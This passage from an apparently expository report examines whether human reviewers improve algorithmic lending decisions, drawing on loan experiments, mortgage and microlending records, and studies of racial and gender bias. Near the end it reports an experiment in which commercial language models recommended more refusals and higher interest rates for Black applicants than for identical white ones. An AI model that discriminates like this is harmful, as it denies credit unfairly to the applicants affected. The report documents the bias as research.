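The trade credit experiment was short, so it does not show how the slider affected lending in the long run. Costello and colleagues could not observe the incentives of the people who moved the slider, and they warn that other kinds of lending may differ. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company that runs the platform. Unlike consumer lenders, the suppliers made credit decisions every month. A supplier that has been too generous can lower the credit line the next month, but a car lender has already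 paid out the full $17,800.

### Explanations and more information

A slider gives people more freedom but doesn't help them use it. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) tested two kinds of help for loan evaluators at a large Asian microloan company: more information about each applicant, and explanations of a machine-learning algorithm's recommendations. Their two-stage experiment varied both, as well as whether the evaluators worked with the algorithm at all.

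*Better together* (2025), an account from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Lu's university, reports that evaluators saw 12 items in the simpler version, such as income, home ownership and repayment of other microloans. The fuller version had about 70, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, phone use, online shopping, spending on games, and how often the applicant visited cinemas, malls or hospitals.

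| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Company's practice before it used AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, about 70 items | 10.6% |
| Algorithm alone, about 70 items | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the algorithm and its explanation, about 70 items | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the algorithm, whose default rate was about half that of evaluators working alone with the same data. Evaluators reduced the rate by another 2.1 percentage points when they had both the explanations and the extra information, but made no further improvement when they had only one of the two.

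A plausible reason is that an explanation shows a reviewer which facts to check, and the additional data lets her check them. A reviewer who learns that income drove a refusal but sees only the 12 usual items has little to check it against, while one who sees 70 items without an explanation does not know which of them mattered. Lu and Zhang report that the combination led evaluators to rethink cases and to connect newly prominent facts with overlooked ones that could correct the algorithm's mistakes.

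This also reduced a gender gap. The algorithm gave a lot of weight to online gaming, which is more common among men. Evaluators who saw this weight could ask whether the rest of the file supported the recommendation. Feature importance might not have the same benefit, because it does not explain individual cases.

Default rates alone do not show whether the evaluators' contribution was worthwhile. Suppose an algorithm approves 1,000 loans, of which 52 would default. Evaluators then refuse 100 of these applicants, including 24 who would have defaulted. The default rate falls from 5.2% to 3.1% (28 of 900 loans), but the evaluators have also turned away 76 people who would have repaid. The lender gains only if a default costs it more than about three times the profit on a repaid loan.

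Staff may not want explanations of an AI's predictions. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who used an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. The participants were not making real loans, so loan officers may behave differently. Still, the study suggests that a lender that ties reviewers' pay to repayment should show them the explanation automatically instead of only on request.

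### Why a few overrides helped and many did harm

*The Power of Disagreement* (2025), by Wang, Zhang and Lu, examines the overrides more closely. Evaluators worked with a loan algorithm in four conditions, with limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's rationale. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions than either did alone, though the gain varied between conditions. ASU News' account of this experiment mentions "encouragement" to think critically, which consisted largely of showing evaluators the rationale.

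Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate, that the gains came from a small number of well-aimed corrections, and that too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Suppose a model decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong, and a reviewer overrides its decisions one by one, starting with the most suspicious. At most 50 of her overrides can correct errors, and any others reverse correct decisions.

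| Overrides | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 40 |
| 60 | 29 | 31 | 52 |
| 200 | 40 | 160 | 170 |

If the reviewer overrides the model 20 times, three out of four overrides are right. Only 14 of the next 40 correct a model error, so they do more harm than good, and only 11 of the last 140 do. As overrides increase from 20 to 200, the reviewer's detection rate rises from 30% to 80%, but the number of wrong decisions more than triples. When a model is right 95% of the time, it makes so few errors that even a perceptive reviewer who overrides it often will mostly overturn correct decisions.

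How far down the list she should go depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *q* be the chance that the model is wrong about a particular file. Overriding it prevents an expected harm of *qL* and causes an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*F*, so she should override only if

*q > F/(L + F)*

With the earlier values for an approved loan ($4,000 and $500), she should override the model once the chance of an error is above 11%, so even the second group of overrides in the table pays for itself. For a refusal the values swap, and she should approve the applicant only if she is at least 89% sure that the model is wrong. Including the applicants' losses moves the two thresholds to 41% and 59%. A lender that gives its staff a single target for overrides, such as 5% of files, ignores the difference between the thresholds.

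When the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, evaluators in the experiment were more likely to disagree with it, and their disagreements were more likely to be right. Suppose the software recommends refusing the car buyer because of low income, but also lists her large monthly savings as a strength. Both can be true, but together they suggest an error in the file, perhaps a payslip that the software misread.

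*The Power of Disagreement* finds no such benefit from merely judging applications differently from the algorithm, which led to more disagreement but did not improve the results. This supports the FDIC's distinction between overrides based on new facts and those based on intuition. According to Lu, showing evaluators the rationale did not greatly increase how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more selective. A lender that tracked only the override rate would therefore have concluded that the explanations had little effect.

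Lu also says the teamwork reduced wrongful denials without significantly increasing risky approvals. This is encouraging, because a reviewer who worries about blame could easily wrongly deny more applicants. His account is qualitative, however, so it does not show how many applicants benefited.

*The Power of Disagreement* and *1 + 1 > 2?* share two authors and tested the same two kinds of help. Their data may overlap, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations. They differ slightly in emphasis, since *1 + 1 > 2?* found that people improved on the algorithm only when they had both kinds of help. The two results are compatible if most of the overall gain came from people who had both.

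### What the experiments varied

The four experiments changed different parts of the process, so their results can look contradictory. In car lending, replacing people with software raised profits. In the other three experiments, giving people a larger or better-informed role alongside software improved some decisions.

| | Jansen and colleagues | Costello and colleagues | *The Power of Disagreement* | Lu and Zhang |
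|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Varied: software or underwriter | Always the supplier | People, algorithm and both compared | People, algorithm and both compared |
| Freedom to adjust the model | None, as nobody reviewed it | Varied: slider or no slider | Evaluators could disagree | Evaluators could disagree |
| Explanation of the model | Not tested | Not tested | Varied | Varied |
| Information for staff | Not varied | Not varied | Varied: limited or rich | Varied: about 12 or 70 items |
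| Review before against review after | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The last row shows the most important gap for a lender choosing between a pause and an audit. None of the four experiments randomly assigned applications to review before or after the decision, and there appears to be no published experiment inside a lender that did. Where people took part, they acted before the credit went out, as at the Chinese small-business lender in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable experiment at a large European savings bank, which compared pure AI advice with advice on which a banker had the final say. However, it concerned investments, and it too varied whether a person was involved rather than when.

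The experiments can therefore help a lender judge whether its reviewers are likely to catch errors, but they don't show how much of the harm an auditor could still undo or how many applicants a delay would drive away. A lender could measure both by randomly dividing the approvals in its referral band into three groups: one reviewed before payout, one reviewed by the same people a month after payout, and one not reviewed at all. It would then compare losses, withdrawn applications and false overrides across the groups.

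The number of loans such an experiment needs depends mainly on how the lender identifies mistakes. If experienced staff reread every file and a pause cuts wrongful approvals from 6% to 3%, about 750 files in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the lender relies on defaults instead, and the pause lowers them from 5% to 4.5%, it needs about 28,000 loans in each group. The car lender's experiment was that large, but its results would have been misleading for the first year and a half.

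## Lenders' records: does human review improve credit decisions?

Lenders rarely assign loans to human review at random, but they keep records of what their staff decided and who repaid. Comparing default rates in these records can mislead when the reviewed loans were riskier from the start. At one European bank, 3.2% of the mortgages that needed a risk manager's approval defaulted within two years, compared with 2.8% of the others, yet the review seems to have cut defaults by more than half. Researchers therefore have to compare loans that were alike before review, or estimate what would have happened without it.

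### A second opinion on risky mortgages

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications to this bank. Berg's January 2014 draft, which covers February 2008 to September 2011, describes the process. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other facts, and the bank's system turned them into a rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst). The rating and the loan-to-value ratio determined who could approve the loan. Loan officers could approve the safer applications on their own, and the bank refused anyone with a rating of 9 or worse. The applications in between, the referral band, went to a risk manager, who made the final decision.

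The risk manager read the documents and could question the loan officer, but did not speak to the borrower. The decision usually took a day or two. Since the bank normally paid out a couple of weeks after the borrower signed, the pause probably delayed few house purchases.

Until May 2009, a risk manager at the bank reviewed only loans for more than 100% of the property's value. The bank then began to require approval for applicants with ratings of 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100%, and for those with a rating of 8 who wanted between 72% and 90%. The table shows how many borrowers in the 90–100% group defaulted within two years.

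| Rating | Before May 2009 | From May 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.4% (no review) | 4.4% (no review) |
| 6 | 14.2% (no review) | 2.5% (reviewed) |
| 7 | 17.4% (no review) | 3.5% (reviewed) |
| 8 | 16.0% (no review) | 4.8% (reviewed) |

Defaults fell for all borrowers, but they fell more at a rating of 6 (by more than four-fifths) than at a rating of 5 (by about half). Berg compares the change for all newly reviewed loans with the change for the others, and estimates that review cut the odds of default by about 59%. He also compares borrowers on either side of the cutoff in the same period, which gives a reduction of 66%. From May 2009, borrowers with a rating of 6 defaulted less often than those with a rating of 5, although the bank considered them riskier.

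A loan officer who wanted to avoid the review could have changed the figures until the application fell outside the band. The bank's system kept the first figures each officer entered, so Berg used those to determine which loans should have needed a review. With those figures, the estimated effect shrank only slightly, from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9.

The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they saw. In a hypothetical group of 100 applicants near the cutoff, five would default within two years. If the risk managers refuse 20 and halve the default rate among the rest to 2.5%, two of the 80 accepted applicants will default. The 20 refused applicants must include the other three future defaulters and 17 people who would have kept up their payments. Refusing them would prevent 60% of the defaults but also turn away about 18% of the good payers.

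This can still be worthwhile for the bank. The average application in the band was for about €139,000, and the bank expected to recover 69% of a loan after a default, so avoiding three defaults saves about €128,000. At Berg's rough margin of 1% a year, the bank would have earned about €56,000 from 20 loans over the same two years. It gains around €700 for each application reviewed, which should easily cover the risk manager's time. These figures leave out the losses of the 17 people who would have repaid.

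The gain depends heavily on the economy. In *Session on "Risk Management"*, a discussion of Berg's paper, DeYoung (2014) points out that the bank widened the band in a downturn, when defaults were high, and asks why it had not done so earlier. If only 2.5 of the 100 applicants would have defaulted and the risk managers still refused 20, the gain would fall to less than €100 per application, before subtracting the risk manager's pay. DeYoung also notes that the effects on the bank's earnings, growth and staff turnover are unknown.

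Some applicants may have gone elsewhere because of the review. Of the applications that needed review, 28% ended in a loan, compared with 43% of the others. Refusing a fifth of the applications that needed review would only lower the share ending in a loan from 43% to about 34%. Part of the remaining gap could be from applicants who accepted another bank's offer while they waited, but applicants in the band were also younger and had less money to spare, so the records do not show how much the delay mattered.

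### Why the risk managers helped

The bank paid its loan officers according to how much they lent. The risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame if too many loans defaulted. In slides from May 2014, Berg compares the risk managers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. He knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives. His presence was enough to make others behave properly, so he rarely had to block a candidate.

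The risk managers may likewise have prevented some bad loans without refusing them, because officers who expected a review prepared their applications more carefully or dropped weak ones. A lender can't count on this when software makes the first decision, because a scoring model produces the same score whether or not someone will review it.

Some of the risk managers' decisions would also be useful in an automated process. In one case that Berg describes, the rent from an applicant's second apartment was counted twice in his income, and the amount included utilities and heating. The risk manager corrected the figure and refused the loan because the applicant could not safely afford it. In another, a young couple on fixed-term contracts applied to borrow €500,000. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw that they had excellent degrees and were likely to keep earning well, and approved the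 loan.

Berg's study is the closest available evidence on using a threshold to pause loans for review, but it tests a person checking another person's proposal. It supports giving reviewers different incentives from sales staff. It is weaker evidence that a reviewer would halve defaults among loans approved by a modern scoring model, which has no sales incentive.

### A half-hour interview in Zhejiang

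*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao, studies a small-business lender based in China's Zhejiang province. Loan officers made all its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software made them from 2021 to mid-2023. When regulators capped interest rates, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, so the software refused too many applicants for the company to grow. The company then hired new loan officers to review the software's recommendations and make the final decisions.

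Its software uses gradient boosting and other machine-learning methods to analyse more than 20,000 variables. It recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the decision. Every application gets this synchronous review, and there is no referral band.

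Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had advised refusing 61% of these loans. The officers lent 27% more on average than the software recommended, at an interest rate 3.6 percentage points lower and for eight months longer.

Chen and colleagues measured the officers' contribution by subtracting the profit they estimated for the software's recommendation from the profit on the actual loan, then dividing the difference by the amount borrowed. The average contribution was negative in the December 2025 version of their paper and positive in the April 2026 revision.

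| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate assumed where the software advised refusal | The software's own suggested rate | The average rate on loans approved the month before |
| Average profit from the software's recommendations | CNY 13,377 | CNY 12,109 |
| Average profit from the officers' decisions | CNY 13,153 | CNY 13,153 |
| Officers' average effect | −0.5% | +0.2% |
| Officers' median effect | 0.02% | 0.18% |
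| Loans on which officers did better | 52% | 57% |

The loans and the officers' profits are the same in both versions. Only the assumption about the software changed, and that turned a small loss into a small gain. The new assumption is more realistic, since a risky borrower might not have accepted the very high rate the software suggested. But because the result depends on this assumption, the study is weak evidence of the officers' average value. A gain of CNY 1,044 a loan should easily cover a half-hour interview, whereas with a loss of CNY 223 the company would lose money on the decision in addition to paying for the interview.

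### What the software would have earned

Chen and colleagues' method also favours the officers by assuming that a borrower offered half the credit limit would borrow half as much. In their example, the software recommends a limit of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% interest, the officer approves CNY 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower takes CNY 100,000. The method assumes that the borrower would have taken only CNY 50,000 under the software's terms. The profit is then CNY 3,491 under the software's terms and CNY 5,933 under the officer's, a gain of 2.4% of the amount borrowed.

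However, the software's limit would have allowed the borrower to take the full CNY 100,000. If he had done so at the higher rate, the company would have earned about CNY 6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost it roughly 1% of the loan. Loan size accounted for 89% of the part of the officers' effect that the December version could attribute to their changes to the recommendations.

Miao Liu of Boston College, in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, finds its treatment of defaults more troubling. The method assumes that a borrower who defaulted under the officer's terms would also have defaulted under the software's. But the officer's larger loan may have caused the default, in which case the method understates the harm the officer did by lending too much.

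The problem is clearest when an officer overrides a refusal. Suppose the software advises refusing an applicant but suggests CNY 100,000 in case the company wants to lend anyway. The officer lends CNY 200,000, and the company loses 40% of it, or CNY 80,000. The method assigns the software a loss of about CNY 40,000, even though the company would have lost nothing by following its advice. The officer's decision therefore appears to have added only about CNY 40,000 to the company's losses, when it actually added CNY 80,000.

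This may not have distorted the average much, because the company eventually recovers the principal of almost all its loans. It may pressure a borrower by contacting his relatives and business associates, and it can sue. A loan can therefore be profitable for the company and still seriously harm the borrower, and the study does not measure that harm.

### When the officers helped and when they did harm

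The officers' effect varied widely between loans, so Chen and colleagues looked for circumstances in which it was better or worse. The table shows the change in the effect associated with each circumstance, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. A value of −1 means that the officers' decisions earned CNY 1,000 less on a loan of CNY 100,000 than they otherwise would have. The numbers are from the April revision.

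| Circumstance | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support for the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer discussed business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
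| Officer was behind on approvals that day | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

The first three rows concern soft information. One officer learned that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. Another found that a client was the plaintiff in a pending lawsuit, which made the lawsuit less of a warning sign than it had seemed. These fit the FDIC's definition of informational overrides.

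Personal ties had the opposite effect. The company assigns applications to officers at random, so an officer gets an applicant from her own province largely by chance. This makes the result more convincing than most of the others, though provinces also differ from one another. Leniency seems to have outweighed any useful knowledge about the borrower that came from a shared origin.

Targets also did harm. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room and rewarded officers for approving more loans. Officers who had fallen behind their targets made less profitable changes. The risk managers in Berg's study had no such reason to approve a loan, which may help explain why they did better.

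The largest negative association was with borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. An officer has to work out how the debts fit together and which lender the borrower would pay first, which is hard to do in a short interview. The December version treated this association as a sign of complexity, while the April revision treats it as a sign of algorithm aversion, on the grounds that officers knew the software was better at such cases and changed its recommendations anyway. The data fit both explanations, which call for different remedies. An officer who finds the case too complex needs help with it, while one who distrusts the software needs evidence of its accuracy.

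Fatigue seems to matter less. Officers did slightly worse around public holidays and during the two hours when they approved the most loans, 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m. Even so, a lender could spread interviews across the day at little cost.

In July 2024, the company began to judge its officers explicitly on the default rate of their loans over the previous 12 months, as well as on how many they approved. Comments about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and the harm associated with shared origins fell from 1.57 points to a level that could be due to chance. But falling behind colleagues, borrowers' other debts and busy hours became more harmful. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new rule made the job more demanding. An officer who has to meet a quantity target and worry about defaults may think harder about each borrower but have less attention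 left at busy times.

The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. The rule applied to all the officers at once, so there is no comparison group. The officers also had six more months of experience by then. In addition, the study includes only loans on which the borrower's drawings had already fallen due, so it leaves out more of the later loans.

The evidence that officers do harm is stronger than the evidence that they help. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that borrowers would have taken the same amount under the software's terms, up to its limit. The negative associations with shared origins, falling behind and other debts remained clear, but the positive associations with family support and business prospects became too weak to distinguish from chance. All the circumstances together explained only about 3% of the variation in the officers' effect, so a lender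 could not use them to predict which individual decisions would turn out badly.

### The missing refusals

The company's records contain only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law does not let it keep information about rejected applicants. With selective labels, a lender usually still has a refused applicant's file and lacks only the repayment outcome, but this company lacks both.

The study therefore can't measure the value of the officers' refusals. The company says officers rarely refused anyone the software had approved, so Chen and colleagues argue that the gap does not affect their conclusions.

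In his discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu asks how many such refusals there were. He would not worry much if they were below 5%, but would want stronger caveats at 20% to 30%. He adds that the gap could make soft information look more valuable than it is. Officers approve doubtful applicants when they hear something encouraging, so the records contain favourable stories from people who got a loan. The records do not show how often an officer wrongly refused someone after hearing something discouraging, or how often an equally good story failed to persuade her.

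The same gap could make personal ties look less harmful than they are. If strict officers refuse marginal applicants and lenient ones approve them, the comparison leaves out the strict officers' best decisions, which are those refusals.

### Verification at LendingClub

*Second Opinions*, a workshop paper by Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), reports a more favourable result, using data from 2007 to 2020 from LendingClub, an American lending platform. An algorithm gave each borrower an interest rate, and some borrowers also went through verification. The researchers matched borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and found that the verified ones paid higher rates. They also found that the extra interest predicted default beyond what the algorithm's rate predicted.

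A higher rate can cause a default by making the loan harder to repay. To separate this effect from better judgement about risk, Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016 that affected interest rates. They concluded that the higher rates mostly reflected risk that borrowers already posed. They thought reviewers had interpreted the same information differently from the algorithm and had perhaps added a margin for caution.

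This conclusion holds only if LendingClub chose borrowers for verification at random and a person then changed the price. The poster presents both as features of the platform but cites no LendingClub document for either. It says the platform "also" selected some borrowers at random when it did not need to review them, which implies that it selected others for a reason. Unless the data separate the two groups, verified borrowers may have been riskier from the start.

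Suppose 1,000 borrowers look identical in the data available to researchers. LendingClub's software uses additional data and flags 200 of them because their stated incomes seem too high for their jobs. It charges these borrowers 15% instead of 13% and sends them for verification. They later default more often. A researcher would find that verified borrowers paid more and that the extra interest predicted default, even if no employee had changed a rate.

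Matching borrowers on their visible profiles cannot rule this out. LendingClub's internal records could, if they showed each borrower's rate before and after verification and marked those selected at random. The study shows that verified borrowers were riskier than they looked, but without such records it is weak evidence that human reviewers discovered the extra risk.

### What people overlook

Woo and colleagues believe that people can improve on an algorithm by rereading the same information, but an earlier study by Liu, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2022), found that a machine-learning model did better than loan officers at a small-business lender. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu found that the officers used fewer pieces of hard information, gave too much weight to whatever stood out, and tended to combine facts linearly.

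Combining facts linearly means adding up warning signs as if each had a fixed effect. Suppose a typical business has a 3% risk of default. Falling sales alone raise the risk to 5%, and so do heavy debts alone. An officer who adds the two effects estimates a 7% risk for a business with both problems. But a business with heavy debts may depend on its sales to make the payments, so the true risk could be 25%. A model trained on many loans can learn the effect of this combination, while an officer who has seen only a few such businesses probably can't. This may partly explain why the officers in Zhejiang did worst with borrowers who already had other loans.

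The officers in Liu's study mainly decided how much to lend, because the other terms were fixed or set by management. The comparison therefore does not show how well they could spot a false document or judge an explanation. A lender could have its reviewers concentrate on those tasks and let the model weigh the known facts. For instance, an officer could use a half-hour interview to ask about the lawsuit and the son's offer to help, instead of going through the accounts again.

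De-Arteaga and colleagues knew which scores were wrong at the child-welfare hotline described earlier, so they could tell that staff resisted faulty ones. The lending records in this section show what happened to a loan after a person decided, but not whether the software had made a mistake that the person could have noticed.

A lender could gather similar evidence whenever it discovers a fault in its data. Suppose a credit bureau sends incorrect balances for a week. The lender later recalculates the scores of 600 applications that its staff reviewed, and finds that the fault changed the model's recommendation on 60 of them. If reviewers had overridden 30 of those 60 recommendations (50%) but only 27 of the other 540 (5%), this would be good evidence that they notice bad data during ordinary work. The lender would not have to wait for anyone to default to get this evidence.

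## Lenders' records: unequal treatment and delay

A reviewer can raise a lender's profit and still treat some groups of applicants worse than others. Researchers cannot detect this from default rates, because much of the harm falls on people who never receive a loan. American mortgage records are more useful because larger lenders have to report each application, the applicant's race, the outcome and, since 2018, what their underwriting software recommended. Researchers can therefore compare the software's recommendation with the lender's final decision on the same application.

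### Mortgage refusals and the software's advice

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) makes this comparison for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Each application went through a system run by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, or by the Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages. These systems combine a statistical model of default with eligibility rules, and they are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender then makes the final decision. The underwriter may refuse an applicant the software recommended, for instance because he cannot document his income, or approve one it did not recommend, for instance because he can explain an old missed payment.

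The table shows how much higher each group's refusal rate was than that of white applicants, in percentage points.

| | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' decisions, all applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Lenders' decisions, same software recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Lenders' decisions, same recommendation and recorded risk | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Software's recommendations, all applicants | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
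| Software's recommendations, same recorded risk | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Recorded risk includes the applicant's credit score, income and debts, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Recorded risk and the software's recommendation together account for more than three-quarters of the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants. The remaining 2 percentage points amount to roughly 13,500 extra refusals among the 676,000 applications from Black borrowers.

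If lenders had followed the software, the gap in refusal rates between Black and white applicants would have been 8.5 points, almost the same as the actual 9.1. Underwriters actually approved about 40% of the applications that the software did not recommend and refused about 7% of those it did. Black applicants had more to gain from these approvals, because the software failed to recommend 14% of them and only 5% of white applicants. If underwriters had overridden the software at the same rates for both groups, they would have refused about 14.4% of Black applicants and 9.7% of white ones, a gap of less than 5 points. In practice, they were more likely to approve a white applicant the software had not recommended and to refuse a Black applicant it had recommended, which brought the gap back to about 9 points. Recorded risk explains slightly more than half of this difference in overrides.

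Bhutta and colleagues think the last 2 points overstate discrimination by underwriters. The software has no access to applicants' race, yet it recommended Black applicants 1.5 points less often than white applicants with the same recorded risk. Its recommendations must have reflected facts missing from the researchers' data, such as savings, and underwriters may have considered such facts too. The unexplained gap was also only 0.7 points at the least strict third of lenders, compared with 3.8 points at the strictest third. Among government-backed loans, borrowers from stricter lenders fell behind less often than borrowers with similar recorded risk at other lenders, which suggests that the stricter lenders were responding to real differences in risk.

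The same pattern may have a less innocent explanation, since a lender that refuses more people has more opportunities to treat them differently. Lenders often attributed the otherwise unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or to information they could not verify. An employee who helps one applicant find a missing payslip but leaves another to work it out alone can cause such a refusal without making a biased credit decision.

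Even so, 2 points is far below the 8 points that a study of Boston mortgages found for the early 1990s. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Bhutta and colleagues kept their estimate of 1 to 2 points for minority applicants.

Technology-based lenders have less personal contact with applicants, but their unexplained gap between Black and white applicants was 3.9 points, about twice as large as at other lenders. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of research by Robert Bartlett and colleagues, reports the opposite pattern in earlier data. Between 2009 and 2015, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that Bartlett's estimates of refusals do not account for credit scores, so Bhutta's figures seem more reliable.

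### Who gets processed first

Staff can also treat applicants unequally by choosing whose file to open first. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied this in the Paycheck Protection Program, under which American lenders made loans to small firms during the pandemic. The government guaranteed the loans in full and fixed their size at two and a half months' payroll, so lenders had no default risk to judge and no terms to set. But they had far more applications than they could process, and the program's first $349 billion ran out in 13 days.

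In this program, lenders used automation to take in applications and verify payrolls, not to predict default. Howell and colleagues inferred the owners' race from names and addresses for 4.2 million loans made between April 2020 and February 2021. Fintech lenders, the most automated group, made 17.4% of the loans but 53.6% of those to Black-owned firms.

Different firms may apply to different lenders, so that comparison alone is weak evidence. Small banks that automated their processing partway through the program provide a better test. The share of their loans going to Black-owned firms started at 4.4% and rose by 6 percentage points more than at similar banks that did not automate. After accounting for differences in the firms and their loans, the relative increase was 4.3 points.

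The online marketplace Lendio provided another test by sending about 280,000 completed applications to lenders almost at random. Fintech lenders were as likely to fund Black-owned firms as other firms. When Lendio sent the application to a conventional lender instead, a Black-owned firm was 3.9 percentage points less likely than a similar firm to get a loan there, and 5.8 points more likely to end up with no loan at all. One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, a company that analyses financial documents for lenders, and another was an unpaid contractor there. Despite these ties, the near-random assignment makes the result fairly convincing.

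A lender with a referral band could order its queue by a rule instead of letting reviewers decide which files to take first, but it would have to choose the rule carefully. The program paid lenders more for larger loans, and Black-owned firms tended to need smaller ones, so a bank that ranked applications purely by revenue would also have put many of these firms at the back. Ranking files by expected gain per minute, as suggested earlier for when reviewers are scarce, could have the same effect.

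These results are compatible with the larger gap at technology-based mortgage lenders. Automation in the pandemic program removed human choices about whom to serve, but a mortgage lender's software must also use data on risk, and its staff must still verify the file.

### Evaluators who favoured women

At an Asian microlender, staff were biased in favour of women. *Uncovering the Source of Evaluation Bias in Micro-Lending* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined 311,200 applications from January 2015 to September 2017 for loans averaging about $460. Evaluators decided the applications without a model and approved about 44%.

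The researchers wanted to separate a mistaken belief about women from a preference for them. Let *s* be an evaluator's estimate of the chance that an applicant will repay, *a* the profit if she does, and *b* the loss if she does not. In their model, the evaluator approves the loan when

*z*[*sa* − (1 − *s*)*b*] − *k* + random variation > 0

Here *z* is the weight the evaluator gives to money, and *k* is the evaluator's dislike of the applicant's group, and is negative if the evaluator prefers that group. A belief that women repay better raises *s*, but it should matter less once the evaluator has seen how a particular woman repaid her earlier loans. A preference changes *k* and does not fade. Because many borrowers applied repeatedly, Hu and colleagues could estimate the two biases separately.

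The researchers also avoided the problem of selective labels, because the company had once approved every applicant for a month. They simulated the evaluators' decisions on those applicants, first with both biases and then without them, and looked at the applicants who repaid.

| Simulated evaluators | Approval rate of good borrowers, women minus men | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| With both biases | 13.8 points | – |
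| Without the preference | 13.2 points | +0.2% |
| Without the belief | 5.9 points | +1.8% |
| Without either | 5.3 points | +2.0% |

Most of the gap came from the belief. It had some basis, since women generally repaid better than men, but the evaluators relied on it too heavily. Correcting this overreliance would have made the lender's treatment of men and women more equal and slightly increased its profit.

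Versions of the research differ on why the company's profits would have risen. In 2021, Hu and colleagues attributed the gain to fewer loans for people who later defaulted, especially women. The abstract of *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to more loans for men who would have repaid. The first explanation implies that the bias mainly caused wrongful approvals, and the second that it mainly caused wrongful denials. A lender should therefore check its own refusals before relying on either.

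The researchers then trained models on the evaluators' decisions. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting. According to the 2026 article, the models inherited both biases, though generally in a weaker form, and became fairer when the researchers removed the evaluators' biases from the training data. An evaluator checking such a model would have little reason to find its decisions odd, because they would partly repeat her own department's past decisions with milder bias.

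### When a person and a model agree

A small difference between lenders' decisions and the software's recommendations does not show that the software is fair. Bhutta and colleagues measured how much the decisions departed from those recommendations and from applicants' recorded risk. If a credit score understates some applicants' ability to repay, the software and the underwriter may both refuse them, and the comparison treats those refusals as explained by recorded risk.

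One reason a score might treat groups unequally is that it is noisier for some of them. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) investigated this possibility for American mortgages. Suppose each of two groups contains 100 applicants who would repay, but the second group has thinner credit files, so its scores are less accurate. The model wrongly refuses 10 of these applicants in the first group and 25 in the second. A reviewer who sees only the scores agrees with every decision, so her override rate is zero for both groups.

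Suppose another reviewer phones employers and corrects 2 of the refusals in the first group and 12 in the second. This reduces the wrongful denials to 8 and 13, a much smaller gap. But she has overridden the model six times as often for the second group, and an auditor who took the model as the standard would conclude that she favoured that group. A gap in overrides can be a sign of bias or of a bias being corrected, and the lender cannot tell which without evidence about who would have repaid.

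Models can also discriminate when no reviewer is involved. NBER reports that minority borrowers paid more even at algorithmic lenders. *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) describes a Lehigh University experiment in which leading commercial language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Those models are now old, and most credit scoring uses other kinds of model, so the experiment is weak evidence of the size of the problem in current lending.

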